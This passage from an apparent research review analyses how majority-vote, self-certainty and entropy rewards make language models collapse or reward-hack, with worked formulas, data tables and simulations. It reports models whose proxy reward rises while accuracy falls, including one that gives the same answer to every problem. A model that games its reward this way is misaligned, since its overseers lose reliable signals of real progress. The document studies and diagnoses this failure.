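Only the last line was wrong in these two rollouts, whereas in the SRT run the working disappeared too. Someone who read the first few paragraphs of each response would think the model was doing well. Measured accuracy can therefore fall even when the model still has the underlying skill, although two rollouts cannot show how often the working stayed correct.

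In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote rewards helped only models with extra mathematical pre-training, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on mathematics while its reward rose. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics.

That last result conflicts with He and colleagues' finding that self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to degrade. The two studies used different models, datasets and limits on response length (2,048 tokens against 7,168). The conflict is a reason not to conclude from a single model that any one of these rewards is safe.

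### Agreement without accuracy

A run can also stall without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, once by majority vote and once with the true answers. They tracked the *majority share*, the fraction of rollouts that give the most common answer. This is also the average majority-vote reward when voting and training use the same rollouts.

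The majority share rose much faster under voting than under gold rewards and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. In the main results, majority voting raised the model's accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. The 62.7% is an upper bound, since that model trained on the test answers. But 22.1% is low for a model that gives almost the same answer every time it attempts a problem. If it always gave a single answer to each problem, 22% would mean about seven right answers and 23 wrong ones.

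Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is milder than the collapse on DAPO because accuracy stopped rising without falling and the model finished well above its starting point. That overall gain means it would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition. Shafayat and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on AIME 2024 with SRT. Nearly every problem ended with a single response and the reward approached its maximum, but accuracy did not fall.

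Agreement among rollouts does not show that an answer is right, because a policy can also settle on a wrong one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two ways for a vote to go wrong. The sample may miss the answer that the policy gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. Sampling more rollouts fixes only the first problem, and it can make a wrong result more consistent. If a problem has two possible answers and the policy picks the correct one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 79% of votes with 15 rollouts and about 95% with 63.

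A majority share that keeps rising after accuracy on the audit set has stopped improving is a warning sign, but a high share by itself is not. In the same paper's measurements of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 AMC problems, with 32 rollouts each, the answers were already nearly unanimous on some problems and badly split on others.

### Early gains in format

Some of the early improvement may have little to do with reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on the 7,500 MATH training problems with three certainty rewards, measuring accuracy every 20 steps up to step 80, or about 1.4 passes through the data. They report that for most of the base models (those without instruction tuning), performance rose for roughly 20 steps and then declined.

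With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B went from 52.4% on MATH-500 to 58.3% at step 20, then down to 45.4% at step 80. Zhang and colleagues sorted its responses by whether the answer was right and whether it appeared in the required format:

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
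| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

The reported accuracy matches the first column, which rose by 28 in the first 20 steps. The total number of right answers fell by two. So the whole early gain came from putting answers in the right format, and only the later loss reflects a change in how many problems the model solved. (The text of the paper gives 235 right answers at step 40. That is the number of wrong ones, so the true fall from step 0 is 30 answers, about half as large as stated.)

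Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had less to gain in this way because instruction tuning had already taught it to follow formats. Its accuracy fell from the start under all three rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 63.6% to 49.6% over the 80 steps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to the model reconsidering less often. They counted 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark where the model reconsiders. The model tends to be unsure of its next token at these points, so a reward for certainty discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps.

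One example asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by *x*² − 1. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13*x* + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, the model gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it simplified the powers correctly but added up the *x* terms wrongly, and it submitted −5*x* + 3 without checking. On this account, training at first reduces the model's excessive checking, but longer training makes it check too little.

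The example is persuasive, but the word counts fit the account less well. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the drop in transitional words came in the first 20 steps, when the number of right answers hardly changed. In Qwen3-4B, transitional words were as frequent at step 80 as at step 20, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2% between those steps. He and colleagues also object that the base models they tested began with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner, so a supply of uncertain tokens did not protect them.

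The pattern of early gain and later loss had exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on self-certainty, was still improving on MATH-500 at step 80. Qwen3-4B, trained on token entropy, rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. The different response limits may explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The limit was 3,072 tokens on MATH-500, where a model that stops checking its work finishes more of its answers, and 20,480 on AIME, which left plenty of room to check. The AIME scores are also coarse, since one problem out of 26 changes the score by about 3.8 percentage points.

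### How long is a long run?

Step counts are hard to compare across these experiments because the batches and datasets differ in size. The table converts each step count into the number of passes over the data and the number of rollouts used for training.

| Run | When accuracy fell | Passes over the data | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | After step 400–600 | About 0.5 | 200,000–300,000 |
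| Most stable settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DAPO | Around step 1,000 | About 4 | 510,000 |
| Majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B, science | After step 500 | About 31 | 260,000 |
| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | After step 20 | About 0.3 | 20,000 |

No single number of steps or passes is safe, because even similar runs can differ. Zhao and colleagues' Intuitor run used the same model, problems and KL coefficient as the run in the last row, but it ended at 61.2% on MATH-500 after about 58 updates, while Zhang and colleagues measured 49.6% at step 60. Smaller differences in the set-up must explain the gap.

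The starting model also affects when collapse occurs. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs on DAPO, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning. In two model families, the larger model collapsed earlier: Qwen3-4B-Base before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version.

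### Which curves reveal the failure?

The proxy reward rose or stayed high in nearly all of these failures, so researchers cannot detect them from its curve. Policy entropy is also hard to interpret, because it fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote run, but the collapsed SRT model produced highly random text.

Average accuracy on an audit set is a much better measure, but it can rise even as the model loses rare correct answers. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training moves these rates to 100% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 32.5% to 50%, but average pass@32 falls from about 90% to 50%, because before training, 32 attempts would have solved the harder problem about 80% of the time.

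The table lists four symptoms. Most can occur without the others, and the first two can accompany real improvement.

| Symptom | Curve that shows it | Curve that can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in form: very short answers, repetition or random text | Response length, read alongside samples of the text | Proxy reward, which can rise because of the drift |
| Narrowing on one prompt: repeated attempts give the same answer | Majority share, or the number of distinct answers per prompt | Average accuracy, which rises if the shared answers are mostly right |
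| One answer across prompts: different problems get the same answer | Share of all prompts that receive the most common final answer | Majority share, which reaches 1 whether or not the prompts have different answers |
| Loss of rare correct answers: the model no longer solves problems it used to solve occasionally | Pass@k on the audit set, with a large *k* | Average accuracy, which can rise as easier problems become reliable |

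## Why does training reinforce the model's first answer?

Majority voting creates a feedback loop. The most common answer earns the reward, which makes that answer more common and more likely to win the next vote. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong. The effect is easiest to calculate when the model is trained on a single problem.

### One problem, one update

Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability *p*, and training changes this to *p′*. The average majority-vote reward is then *p′*, because only responses with that answer score 1. A KL penalty sets this reward against the cost of moving away from the current policy. The best policy doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that earn the same reward, since that would add to the cost and gain nothing. The objective therefore depends only on *p′*:

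*p′* − β × [*p′* log(*p′*/*p*) + (1 − *p′*) log((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p′* is zero, which gives

log(*p′*/(1 − *p′*)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/β

So the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). Solving for *p′* gives the formula that He and colleagues use:

*p′* = *p*·exp(1/β) / (*p*·exp(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

The table shows three successive updates with β = 1, for a model that initially gives the majority answer 40% of the time, a second answer 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. Each update measures the KL penalty from the policy that the previous update produced.

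| Updates | Majority answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

These numbers are the same whichever answer is correct. Accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is right.

The calculation depends on updating the reference policy each time. Most runs instead measure the penalty from the model as it was before this training, which would keep the optimum at 0.64 however long training lasted. But β = 1 is a far stronger penalty than researchers use. At β = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, exp(1/β) is about 72 billion, so even the first optimum is almost exactly 1. The default runs in He et al. had no KL penalty. In practice, the policy doesn't jump straight to the majority answer mainly because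 the gradient steps are small.

### Does the probability have to reach 1?

He and colleagues state a theorem about repeating this process. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, with the gap shrinking by a factor of exp(−1/β) per step. In the limit, the policy produces only responses that end in the initial majority answer, with the same relative probabilities as before training.

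Those two assumptions are not enough. The formula for *p′* gives the probability that training would reach if it fully optimised a fixed reward. A single gradient step goes only part of the way, so *p′* sets a maximum size for the step but no minimum. Suppose the probability goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, each rise half the size of the last. With β = 1, every step stays below the maximum and the probability keeps rising, but it converges to 0.60.

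The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to *p′*. Convergence to 1 does follow from this, but usually at a slower rate. If every step covers the fraction η, then near the end each one multiplies the gap by about

1 − η × (1 − exp(−1/β))

With β = 1, a full step leaves 37% of the gap, and a step that goes a tenth of the way leaves 94%. The theorem's stated rate is correct only for full steps near the end. The first update in the table above leaves 59% of the gap.

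It isn't clear that real training meets the stronger assumption. As *p* rises, more groups of rollouts are unanimous and produce no update. At *p* = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous. In the simplest model, where gradient ascent adjusts only the log-odds of the majority answer, η shrinks towards zero. The probability still approaches 1, but its gap from 1 after *k* steps is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, which is slower than any geometric rate.

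The convergence that He and colleagues measured looks roughly geometric. They trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer's share of the rollouts rose from 7% to 15% at the start to 80% to 91% by step 20, and to at least 98.5% on every problem by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the gap between that share and 1 shrank by about 8% to 12% per step on average. For exp(−1/β) to produce that rate, β would have to be around 8 to 13, roughly 200 times DeepSeekMath's penalty or more. The experiment therefore supports convergence towards 1 but not the stated rate.

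The majority answer also never changed on these problems, as the theorem requires. But the vote is much more stable with 1,024 rollouts than with the eight that He and colleagues normally used. An answer with a 7% share would be missing from more than half of all groups of eight, and a different answer would win in those groups.

Across a whole dataset, training does change some majority answers. If every problem converged to its initial majority answer, the trained model's accuracy would equal the untrained model's majority accuracy. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a majority accuracy of 50.8% with 1,024 samples before training, but its average single-sample accuracy after majority-vote training was 68.1%, so some wrong majority answers must have become right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The paper gives the test as AIME 2024,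 but it may have named the wrong test, since Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% there for the 7B model.

Wilson and colleagues found the same on held-out problems, where wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. They attribute this to updates from other problems in the batch outweighing the problem's own. The theorem leaves those updates out, so it describes only the pressure from a problem's own reward, which other problems can add to or overcome.

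### Sharpening towards a fixed target

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, gave an earlier theory of sharpening. They ask why a model that learns only from its own output should improve, since it receives no new information. They suggest that a good response can be hard for a model to find but easy for it to recognise. Calculating how likely the model is to produce a given response is easy, but finding its single most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known.

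In their main analysis, the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the untrained model. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the untrained model)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every response's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

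This differs from majority voting in two ways. The untrained model sets the scores once, so there is no feedback loop between training and the scores. The theory also compares whole responses, while a vote compares only final answers. Suppose ten solutions, each with probability 0.04, end in answer A, and a single solution with probability 0.10 ends in answer B. Answer A wins a vote by 40% to 10%, but sharpening towards the most likely response eventually favours answer B. The "first answer" that training reinforces can therefore depend on the reward, even for the same untrained model.

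Huang and colleagues tested the idea by sampling 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. On MATH, the correct responses from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to have higher log-probabilities than the incorrect ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on the kept responses also improved performance.

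The theory requires *coverage*, meaning that the untrained model must already give enough probability to good responses. If it almost never produces one, choosing the best of 50 samples will not help. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can partly avoid this condition by deliberately exploring unlikely responses, which ordinary sampling from the policy does not do. They also assume that likely responses are good ones, and acknowledge that this is not clear in advance. Reward hacking can still occur when the scores are fixed, since Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer.

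### Votes that more rollouts can and cannot fix

For problems with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calculates how often each of its two sources of error, an unlucky sample and a wrong most likely answer, produces a wrong label. Let *V* be the probability that a vote among *m* rollouts does not select the policy's most likely answer. The label is wrong with probability *V* if that answer is right, and with probability 1 − *V* if that answer is wrong, because then only an unlucky sample can produce the right label.

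The paper bounds *V* in terms of ρ, the chance that a single rollout is correct:

*V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²)

More rollouts therefore drive *V* towards zero, but this reduces label errors only when the most likely answer is right:

| Chance that one rollout is correct | Wrong labels with 15 rollouts | Wrong labels with 63 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 40% | 79% | 95% |

In the second row, sampling error is useful because it sometimes lets the correct answer win the vote, which pushes the policy in the right direction. The correct answer wins about one vote in five with 15 rollouts, but only one in 20 with 63. These wins disappear as training makes the wrong answer more common.

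This may help explain why a larger group can be better in one experiment and worse in another. In the paper's runs on AMC, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts, larger groups gave steadier labels and accuracy. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, larger groups made Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapse sooner. If the second model's most likely answers were wrong more often, larger votes would have reinforced more mistakes. Neither paper tests that explanation, and He and colleagues instead emphasise that a larger vote pushes the model more strongly.

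The two-answer assumption makes the correct answer look more vulnerable than it usually is in mathematics. With two answers, the correct one needs more than half the probability to win, but with many possible answers, 30% can be enough if the wrong ones are scattered. The most common answer is still correct on some problems and wrong on others. Which kind a problem is cannot be determined from the votes alone, because a confident wrong majority looks exactly like a confident right one.

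In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start, yet agreement among the rollouts rose steadily until it was nearly complete. Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rise in agreement is more telling than the drop in accuracy, because it shows that the model became consistent on problems it could almost never solve.

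### Problems trained one at a time

To test how often training changes a model's answer, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems for 100 passes, checking its greedy answer throughout. The reward was the average log-probability of the response's tokens, so the experiment tests sharpening in general, not the majority-vote theorem.

Training changed the greedy answer from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. With so few problems, the true share of problems where correctness changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

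The three exceptions show that training does not always reinforce the greedy answer. At each step, the reward favours whichever of the eight rollouts has the highest average log-probability. On the two problems that improved, this rollout was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

He and colleagues then picked six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. They trained the model on each one separately and tested it on the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. Although training rewarded mostly wrong responses, the model's greedy answers to both test problems became correct.

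The result is less surprising given that the model's most confident samples on the two test problems were already usually right. Training on any problem with this reward may make the model more decisive in general, which helps where its confident answers are correct. The test problems therefore favoured this outcome. A fairer test would also include problems on which the model is confidently wrong, where the same training might do harm.

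### Why the starting model matters

If training mostly strengthens what a model already prefers, its results should depend heavily on the model's earlier training. He et al. compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed early on DAPO, but its fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, improved at first and collapsed later.

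The difference was larger between Qwen2.5-1.5B, which collapsed, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which stayed stable. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was also stable without SFT.

Instruction tuning affected the two families differently. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned one lasted longest, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement by about step 180, as the base model did. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model will be stable.

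He et al. propose measuring a model's suitability for reinforcement learning by how long it takes to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting also gained more from training with gold rewards. They define collapse as the step at which less than 1% of the rewards match the gold rewards, so the measure requires the correct answers, although they say it needs no labels.

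*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the outcome can vary with the model. The table gives accuracy before and after training on the test problems themselves with TTRL, Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% → collapse | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% → 3.3% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
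| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% → 15.2% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% → collapse | 43.5% → collapse |

On AIME 2025, the two models with the highest starting accuracy gained far more than the other three. On MMLU-Pro, starting accuracy predicted the change less well. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost 7.6 points and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gained 10.7, though they began within two points of each other. Voting depends on whether a model's mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one wrong answer, which average accuracy does not show. MMLU-Pro is also multiple choice, so wrong answers coincide more easily than when the model can write any number.

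### When can a model learn from weak rewards?

Rahman and colleagues tried to identify what a starting model needs. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, keeping only problems that the model solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. They weakened the supervision by training on very few problems, corrupting the gold answers, or using label-free rewards.

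In the first experiment, each model trained on eight problems with gold rewards. Rahman and colleagues recorded when the training reward *saturated*, or first reached 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows how many percentage points each model had gained by then on two tests in the same subject. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science problems, and Quantum Lock and Largest Island are types of graph puzzle.

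| Subject and model | Saturation step | Gains by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500 29.7, AMC 18.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH-500 32.1, AMC 12.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH-500 10.8, AMC 8.8 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard 14.5, GPQA 16.9 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard 6.4, GPQA 13.3 |
| Science, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard 1.8, GPQA 11.9 |
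| Graphs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Quantum Lock 8.3, Largest Island 19.8 |
| Graphs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Quantum Lock 10.1, Largest Island 1.8 |

The Llama models saturated fastest and usually gained least. Rahman and colleagues conclude that these models memorised the eight answers, while the Qwen models learned methods they could use elsewhere. Faster saturation did not always mean smaller gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated earlier than the mathematics model but gained more on MATH-500, and Llama gained more than Qwen on Quantum Lock.

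The second experiment is closer to majority voting. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the gold answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, the one a wrong majority vote would usually reward. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. Llama did worse on mathematics and science once the share of corrupted answers reached 50%, as did Qwen on graphs. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with corrupted answers as with correct ones.

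The corrupted answers in this experiment stayed fixed, and the remaining gold answers kept training the model towards correct solutions. In a majority-vote run, the labels change with the policy, so a problem with a correct label can later get a wrong one. The 70% tolerance therefore does not guarantee that a majority-vote run is safe when fewer than 70% of its votes are wrong. The changing labels may also explain why, in the third experiment, majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pre-training.

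Rahman and colleagues also asked whether the models that failed gave responses that varied too little. They had another language model group the responses by meaning, and found that Llama's responses to mathematics problems varied more than Qwen's. But Llama lacked *faithfulness*, which they define as reasoning that logically supports the final answer. Many of its correct answers followed reasoning that did not justify them.

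Faithfulness alone separates the models less well in the other subjects. Nearly all the models scored high in science, and Qwen and Llama scored similarly on graphs. Only variety among the faithful responses matched the pattern in all three subjects. However, the researchers derived that measure from the same comparison they use it to explain. It also relies on a language model's judgements, which they checked against human judgements only on a small scale.

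In a final experiment, Rahman and colleagues changed the starting model directly. They took Llama-3.2-3B before instruction tuning and further pre-trained one copy on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both versions on 43,500 mathematics problems, with examples that showed either the full reasoning or only the final solution. They trained each resulting model with eight problems, with 70% of the answers corrupted, or with majority voting.

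Under majority voting, only the models fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially. The one that also had the extra pre-training did best in all three settings. Without it, fine-tuning on full reasoning gave modest gains with eight problems and with majority voting, but none with corrupted answers. The standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve in any setting.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, because all the new models share an origin. But it doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause, since imitating full solutions can also improve a model's accuracy and change how it approaches a problem. The method also isn't fully label-free, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning examples with correct final answers.

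The experiment does not show whether a better starting model prevents collapse or only delays it. Its stated length was 496 updates, and Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, which also used 512 rollouts per step, was still near its peak at that point.

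## Why can every problem end with the same answer?

Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model answered 1 to every problem. The reward alone does not explain this, because a model can earn the full majority-vote reward either by giving every problem the same answer or by giving each problem its own answer every time. The feedback loop in the previous section pushes each problem towards its own most common answer, which can make a model confidently wrong but would still leave different problems with different answers.

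Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving the same answer to every problem can be easier to learn than mathematics, and that whether a model learns to do this depends on the size of the dataset. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the rollouts for each problem soon agree and training stalls. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement. Always answering 1, for example, raises agreement on all of these problems at once.

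### More problems, more collapse

He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO. Every run used 32 problems per step and lasted 600 steps.

| Problems in the subset | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
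| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

They repeated the runs on the three smallest training sets with three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain the collapse on the larger sets. Another comparison in the paper lacks this control. After one pass over each of four datasets, clear hacking appeared only on the two largest (about 40,000 and 56,000 problems), but a pass over a larger dataset also takes more steps.

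He et al. suggest that a model trained on 32 problems overfits to them without changing its general behaviour, while a larger set forces broader changes. They report that the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This evidence is weak because they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, and a collapse would raise it whatever the cause, so the higher figure may be a result of the collapse.

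They also tried 32 problems chosen to be as misleading as possible. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and kept problems whose most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of the responses. Training used a vote among eight rollouts for each problem. One or two of the 32 votes were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model grew more consistent in its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. Training on almost entirely wrong votes therefore doesn't necessarily harm performance on other problems. The gains may have come from better formatting or from a general increase in decisiveness, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

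A different experiment in the paper's appendix had the opposite result. He and colleagues generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and then made one update per prompt. The majority-vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. They present this as support for their single-problem formula. But each prompt supplied only one update, so the complete agreement must have come largely from updates on other prompts. The rollouts were also badly out of date by the end, which could itself have damaged the model.

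He et al. diagnose hacking from the gap between the majority-vote reward and the gold reward. They do not report how often different problems ended with the same answer, so it is unclear whether the model in a failed 512-problem run gave every problem the same answer, as happened with SRT, or gave many different wrong answers.

### One shared parameter

In October 2026, Ding proposed a mechanism that would explain both the constant answer and the effect of dataset size. Ding first considers a single problem with two possible answers, plus and minus. The model answers plus with probability *p*, and each update takes a majority vote among three rollouts.

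With mean-centred advantages, a unanimous vote changes nothing, and a two-to-one vote moves the log-odds of plus by a fixed amount towards the winner. Plus wins two to one with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and minus with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The difference between these is 3*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), so the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Ding calls *F* the drift. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes its size but not its shape. The drift is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is, so it makes the more likely answer even more likely. It is strongest at *p* ≈ 0.79 and *p* ≈ 0.21, where its size is about 0.096. Raising the log-odds of plus raises the drift between those two values and lowers it outside them.

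Ding then links many problems through one shared parameter, *v*:

log-odds of plus on problem *i* = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*

Each problem has its own parameter *u*ᵢ, and a shared parameter *v* moves every problem in the same direction with strength λ. In a language model, *v* could represent a preference for a certain number, format or answer length.

Suppose half the problems lean towards plus with log-odds of 0.5 (*p* = 0.62) and the other half lean equally towards minus. Their pushes on *v* cancel. If chance then shifts the log-odds of every problem by 0.1 towards plus, the drift on the plus problems rises from 0.058 to 0.067, and the drift on the minus problems weakens from −0.058 to −0.047. The average is now about +0.010, so training pushes *v* further towards plus and the shift grows.

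The same shift dies out if the model starts confident. With log-odds of 2 (*p* = 0.88), the drift becomes 0.076 on the plus problems and −0.084 on the minus problems. The average is −0.004, which pushes *v* back. Only undecided problems, those with *p* between 0.21 and 0.79, amplify a common shift. None of this depends on whether the answers are correct.

### A race that depends on the number of problems

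While the common shift grows, the model also becomes more certain of each problem's own answer. Once the problems leave the unstable range, the shift stops growing. Collapse happens if the shift grows large enough to flip the minority problems before then.

The number of problems, *N*, matters because each problem's own parameter receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, whereas the shared parameter receives a signal from every problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to become certain, and the shift has more time to grow. If *a* is the initial log-odds in favour of each problem's preferred answer and *w* is the common shift, then, in suitable units of time:

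- *a* grows at the rate *F*(*a*)/*N*
- *w* grows at the rate λ² × *F*′(*a*) × *w*, where *F*′ is the slope of the drift with respect to the log-odds

The strength λ appears squared because each problem affects *v* in proportion to λ, and *v* affects each problem in proportion to λ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the growth of log *w* for each unit of *a*:

λ² × *N* × *F*′(*a*)/*F*(*a*)

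Adding this up until the problems leave the unstable range gives a total growth in log *w* of

λ² × *N* × ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)]

where *F*\* ≈ 0.096 is the drift at the edge of the range. If random sampling creates an initial shift of size δ, the shift reaches a size of about 1 when the number of problems is

*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)])

For *a* = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the drift *F*(*a*) is 0.0576, so ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)] is 0.514. The critical number is then 4.605/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 224 problems. Changing one value at a time gives:

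| Change | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| None | 224 |
| Smaller initial shift, δ = 0.001 | 336 |
| Weaker sharing, λ = 0.1 | 896 |
| More confident start, *a* = 1 (*p* = 0.73) | About 2,000 |
| *a* above 1.317 (*p* above 0.79) | No collapse at any number |

The formula is consistent with the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems, but it does not predict that threshold, because nobody has measured λ for a language model and some value of λ would fit almost any threshold.

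### Simulations

Ding simulated this system with real sampling and voting. The initial preferences were evenly balanced between plus and minus, and 80% of them were correct. Accuracy stayed near 80% with few problems, but with many, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50% because every problem got the same answer. Near the critical number of problems, runs with identical settings could end with either result, depending on chance early in training.

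With δ = 0.01, the formula gives thresholds of 896 problems for λ = 0.1 and 224 for λ = 0.2, but the simulated thresholds were lower, at about 536 and 100. This is partly because the sampling noise acted like an initial shift of about 0.02, and partly because the minority problems flip before the shift reaches 1. The formula predicted the scaling with λ more accurately. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 cut the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, a slightly steeper drop than the predicted 1/λ². Confident models never flipped an answer, even with ten times as much training.

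Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, the kind of optimiser normally used to train language models, raised Ding's threshold about ninefold. Larger groups of rollouts also raised it, from 548 problems with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16. But in He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, larger groups made the model collapse sooner. The results may be compatible, because Ding's threshold measures how many problems it takes to cause a collapse, while "sooner" refers to the number of training steps. DAPO could contain far more problems than the threshold for every group size.

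Ding also added a second kind of sharing, in which raising certainty on one problem also raises certainty in the preferred answer to each of the others. This simple form of generalisation protects against collapse because problems leave the unstable range sooner. When this sharing was strong enough, no run collapsed with any number of problems up to 32,768.

### A small network

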